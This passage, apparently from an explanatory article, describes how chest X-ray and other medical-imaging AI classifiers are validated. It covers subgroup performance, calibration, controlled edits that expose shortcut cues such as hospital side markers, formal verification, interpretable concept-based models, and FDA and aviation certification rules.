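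A validation study therefore provides evidence about only one set of weights. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave points out that researchers often publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that the same directions can produce many different models. A hospital needs test results for the network it will install. A developer can also train several networks and keep the one that performs best in stress tests. That network then needs another test on new images, because part of its lead will be due to luck.

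### Results for groups of patients

An overall score can hide poor performance for some patients. To check for this, evaluators can divide the labelled images into groups and calculate a score for each. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions, grouping the images by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The versions differed more in their accuracy on type IV than random grouping of the images would usually produce (p = 0.03). These results, which the researchers call exploratory, suggest that a retrained network may perform differently for some patients even if its overall accuracy has not changed.

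Such tests are difficult when some groups are small. The test set had 2,619 images of skin type III and 109 of type V. If a network is right 80% of the time for both types, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for type III and 7.5 for type V. A random sample of patients is suitable for measuring overall accuracy, but the assessor usually has to collect extra images from the less common groups to measure accuracy within them.

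Dividing patients by a suspected cue can also expose a spurious signal. Zech and colleagues warn that a network for collapsed lungs may learn to recognise the chest tube that doctors use as treatment. Suppose 80% of the test patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, and the network catches 95% of those patients but only 50% of those without one. Its overall sensitivity is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

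It would catch only half in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had treatment. Someone has to think of recording which patients have a tube, and then do it. Five yes-or-no characteristics already give 32 combinations, and many will contain too few patients to test.

### Checking the network's confidence

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

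P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Developers usually estimate the error by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and confidence_b is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. On average, the network overstates its confidence by 7.5 percentage points.

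A network can have a low calibration error without being useful. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. The error also depends on how the developer chooses the bins, and averages can hide opposite errors in different groups. The assessor needs both the calibration error and the AUC, which measures how well the network ranks patients but not whether its probabilities are accurate. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

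Calibration is particularly likely to fail when the disease is rarer or more common at the new hospital. Suppose a network calibrated for Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays were positive, gives an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai the odds of pneumonia before seeing the image are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, so the image must have raised them by a factor of 1.92 to reach even odds. At NIH the starting odds are about 0.012, so the same evidence raises them to 0.023, a probability of roughly 2%.

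Zech and colleagues plotted the observed frequency of pneumonia against the predicted probability, which should give a line with a slope of 1 if the probabilities are accurate. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. A developer who checks for such errors in the probabilities can correct them fairly easily by adjusting the probabilities to labelled local cases.

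Checking a network only on familiar equipment is not enough. D'Amour and colleagues compared two versions of an eye-disease network and found that their calibration was nearly identical for each of the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth.

### Editing a suspected cue

None of these measurements identifies the cue behind a failure. A controlled edit does, if the assessor already has a suspect. The general procedure is as follows:

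1. Choose images in which the correct answer is certain.
2. Add, remove or move the suspected cue and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the network on both versions and record the change in its output.
4. Make meaningless edits of the same size to the same images, to find out how much the network reacts to any disturbance.
5. Repeat this on many images and count how often the diagnosis changes.

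DeGrave and colleagues applied most of this procedure to the side markers. They exchanged the markers of a positive and a negative image and measured the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63. For comparison, they exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. If r of the n random patches have a larger effect than the marker, the p-value is

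p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

For the positive image, p was 1/1,001, so no random patch had a larger effect than the marker. For the negative image, p was 5/1,001, so four random patches raised the output more than the marker did. Without these controls, nobody would know that a patch with no marker can occasionally have such an effect. The published numbers come from one pair of images, so they can't be used to estimate how often markers change a diagnosis.

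An edit can also mislead if it leaves visible seams or creates an impossible picture. Some cues, such as the sharpness of a whole image, cannot be cut out, so the assessor can blur or sharpen the image with software or examine the training data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that respond to one feature, such as sharpness or contrast, to test whether that feature could separate COVID-19 cases from the others. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 means that the feature predicts the diagnosis in that collection. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This test shows that a network could have learned the shortcut, but an edit is still necessary to find out whether it did.

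Heatmaps can suggest which image features to test. In the COVID-19 networks, they highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. Editing the images showed that the markers and the position of the shoulders affected the output, and testing on X-rays from other hospitals measured how much shortcuts as a whole reduced performance. All three methods are useful because an edit can only test a feature that has already been chosen, and a lower score at a new hospital does not reveal its cause. The order can vary; DeGrave and colleagues noticed the lower scores first and used heatmaps to look for the reason.

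The researchers conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, since external tests can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. Their results support searching deliberately for shortcuts, but heatmaps were only one way they searched. Averaging all the X-rays from each source also made the different markers visible, without using a network. They also trained a separate image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. It altered the lungs, as it should have, but also the markers and the borders. The classifiers usually changed their answers when given the altered images. This confirmed that they used some of the altered features, but it could not show which ones because the generator changed several at once.

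### What formal verification can prove

Every test described so far uses a finite number of images. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried. For an image classifier, the usual property is that the answer stays the same if each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε.

Consider an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, and a network that reports disease when

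s = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

is positive. Here s is 0.6. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.8, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The first term is therefore at least 0.4 and the second at most 0.2, so s is at least 0.2. That proves the network reports disease for all of the infinitely many images in this range.

With changes of up to 0.2, the same calculation only guarantees that s is at least −0.2, so the proof fails. The property still holds, because the lowest value s can reach is 0.2. The calculated bound is too loose because it combines the worst cases for the two terms, and no single image produces both. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid it but can take far too long. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of networks with such units is NP-complete,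 so in practice the time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

Katz and colleagues verified useful properties of small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units and five inputs. The inputs were quantities such as another aircraft's distance and speed, so people could write down what the network should do when, for example, the other aircraft was far away and slow. Nobody can write "the patient has pneumonia" as a condition on pixels. For an X-ray classifier, verification can rule out the possibility that tiny changes, up to a size ε, alter the answer for a particular image. But that answer may be wrong, and a different scanner changes images by far more than ε.

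### Matching claims with evidence

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Population accuracy | Results on a random, carefully labelled sample of the patients the hospital will scan | A clearly lower result on a new sample, or the discovery that many labels are wrong |
| Group performance | Separate results for each group, with enough cases for a narrow margin of error | A gap in one group that is too large to be chance |
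| Stability | External validation at several sites, stress tests of the installed network, and regular checks after installation | A decline at a new site, with a new scanner or in a later year; retraining also makes the old evidence out of date |
| Calibration | A low calibration error on local patients, overall and within groups | Observed frequencies that differ from the stated probabilities, for example after the disease becomes rarer |
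| Valid cues | Edits of each suspected cue with control edits, and results for patients who have the disease without the cue or the cue without the disease | An edit that changes diagnoses although the signs of disease are the same |

Evidence that a network relies on valid cues is the least complete, because nobody can list every cue it might use. Formal verification adds a narrow guarantee that the network is stable.

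### Building a model that people can read

Another option is to use an inherently interpretable model instead of an opaque network. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to such models. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Images are a harder case because pixels are not meaningful in this way.

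Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed one solution in 2020, the concept bottleneck model. The first part of the model turns the image x into scores for named concepts c, and the second part uses only those scores to make the prediction y:

x → c → y

For pneumonia, the second part might be y = 2 · cloudiness + fluid. An X-ray that scores 0.9 for cloudiness and 0.2 for fluid gets 2.0. If a radiologist sees no fluid, she can set that score to zero, and the result becomes 1.8. She can follow the second part completely. However, experts must label the concepts in the training images, and the model cannot use a sign of disease that is missing from the list.

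The first step of a concept bottleneck model, which scores the concepts, is still usually a deep network. It could compute "cloudiness" from a hospital's marker in the image, and the readable formula that uses the score would not reveal this. In 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues applied heatmaps to these models and found that the concept scores often did not depend on the parts of the image where the concepts were. People can also misjudge networks designed to be interpretable, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. An interpretable model therefore needs the same tests as any other, though an assessor has a better idea of what to test.

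Recent work has tried to make the approach practical for much larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model with eight billion weights. The last author, Julius Adebayo, had led the randomisation tests of heatmaps and the experiments with planted faults. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion words and word fragments with them. The finished model scores each word it might produce as an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder that covers everything else.

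They trained models with and without this concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly less efficient, but this loss did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The first comparison is better evidence of how interpretability affects performance, since the second also reflects the difference in computation.

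These are the developers' own results. An exact sum does not guarantee that each concept matches its label, because the labels come from another trained model, which can make mistakes. The remainder can also contain whatever the concepts leave out, although Madsen and colleagues report that larger models relied on it less. The work concerns text, and a comparable X-ray model would need a large library of visual signs, with labels that radiologists would have to check.

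### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that reads X-rays. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit, with separate chapters on the device and its labelling, risks, data, model development, validation, monitoring after release and cybersecurity. It also recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age. Information for users accompanies performance validation and does not replace it. The recommendations are not binding, and manufacturers may propose another way to meet the law.

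An explanation can help some other software avoid this review. US law excludes certain decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, which summarises FDA guidance of January 2026. Developers must also describe the data, validation and limitations in plain language. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* adds that the software must not analyse medical images, so an X-ray classifier remains a medical device however good its heatmaps are.

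For programs that qualify, a clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's. The experiment on respiratory failure is a reason for caution, because clinicians followed a biased model even when they could see its explanations. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new guidance dropped a discussion of automation bias, or over-reliance, as a factor in deciding which programs qualify. The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

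The FDA is still developing its approach. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

Aviation has a stricter tradition of certification, in which an independent body confirms in writing that a product meets specified requirements. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers with a focus on transport and found that no method yet existed for certifying machine learning in this sense. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers of the most critical programs to test every condition that contributes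 to a decision in the code. This works when programmers have written the decisions as rules. But the code that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a few images may run all of it, whatever the network has learned.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a more general alternative with three requirements. The specification must describe the behaviour people want, the system must meet that specification under foreseeable conditions, and any part the specification does not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Tambon and colleagues note that the lack of a clear checklist makes these requirements hard to enforce. Performance tests mainly address the second requirement. Explanation methods might help with the third, which for a classifier would include checking whether it has learned to respond to something irrelevant, such as a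 hospital tag. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation.
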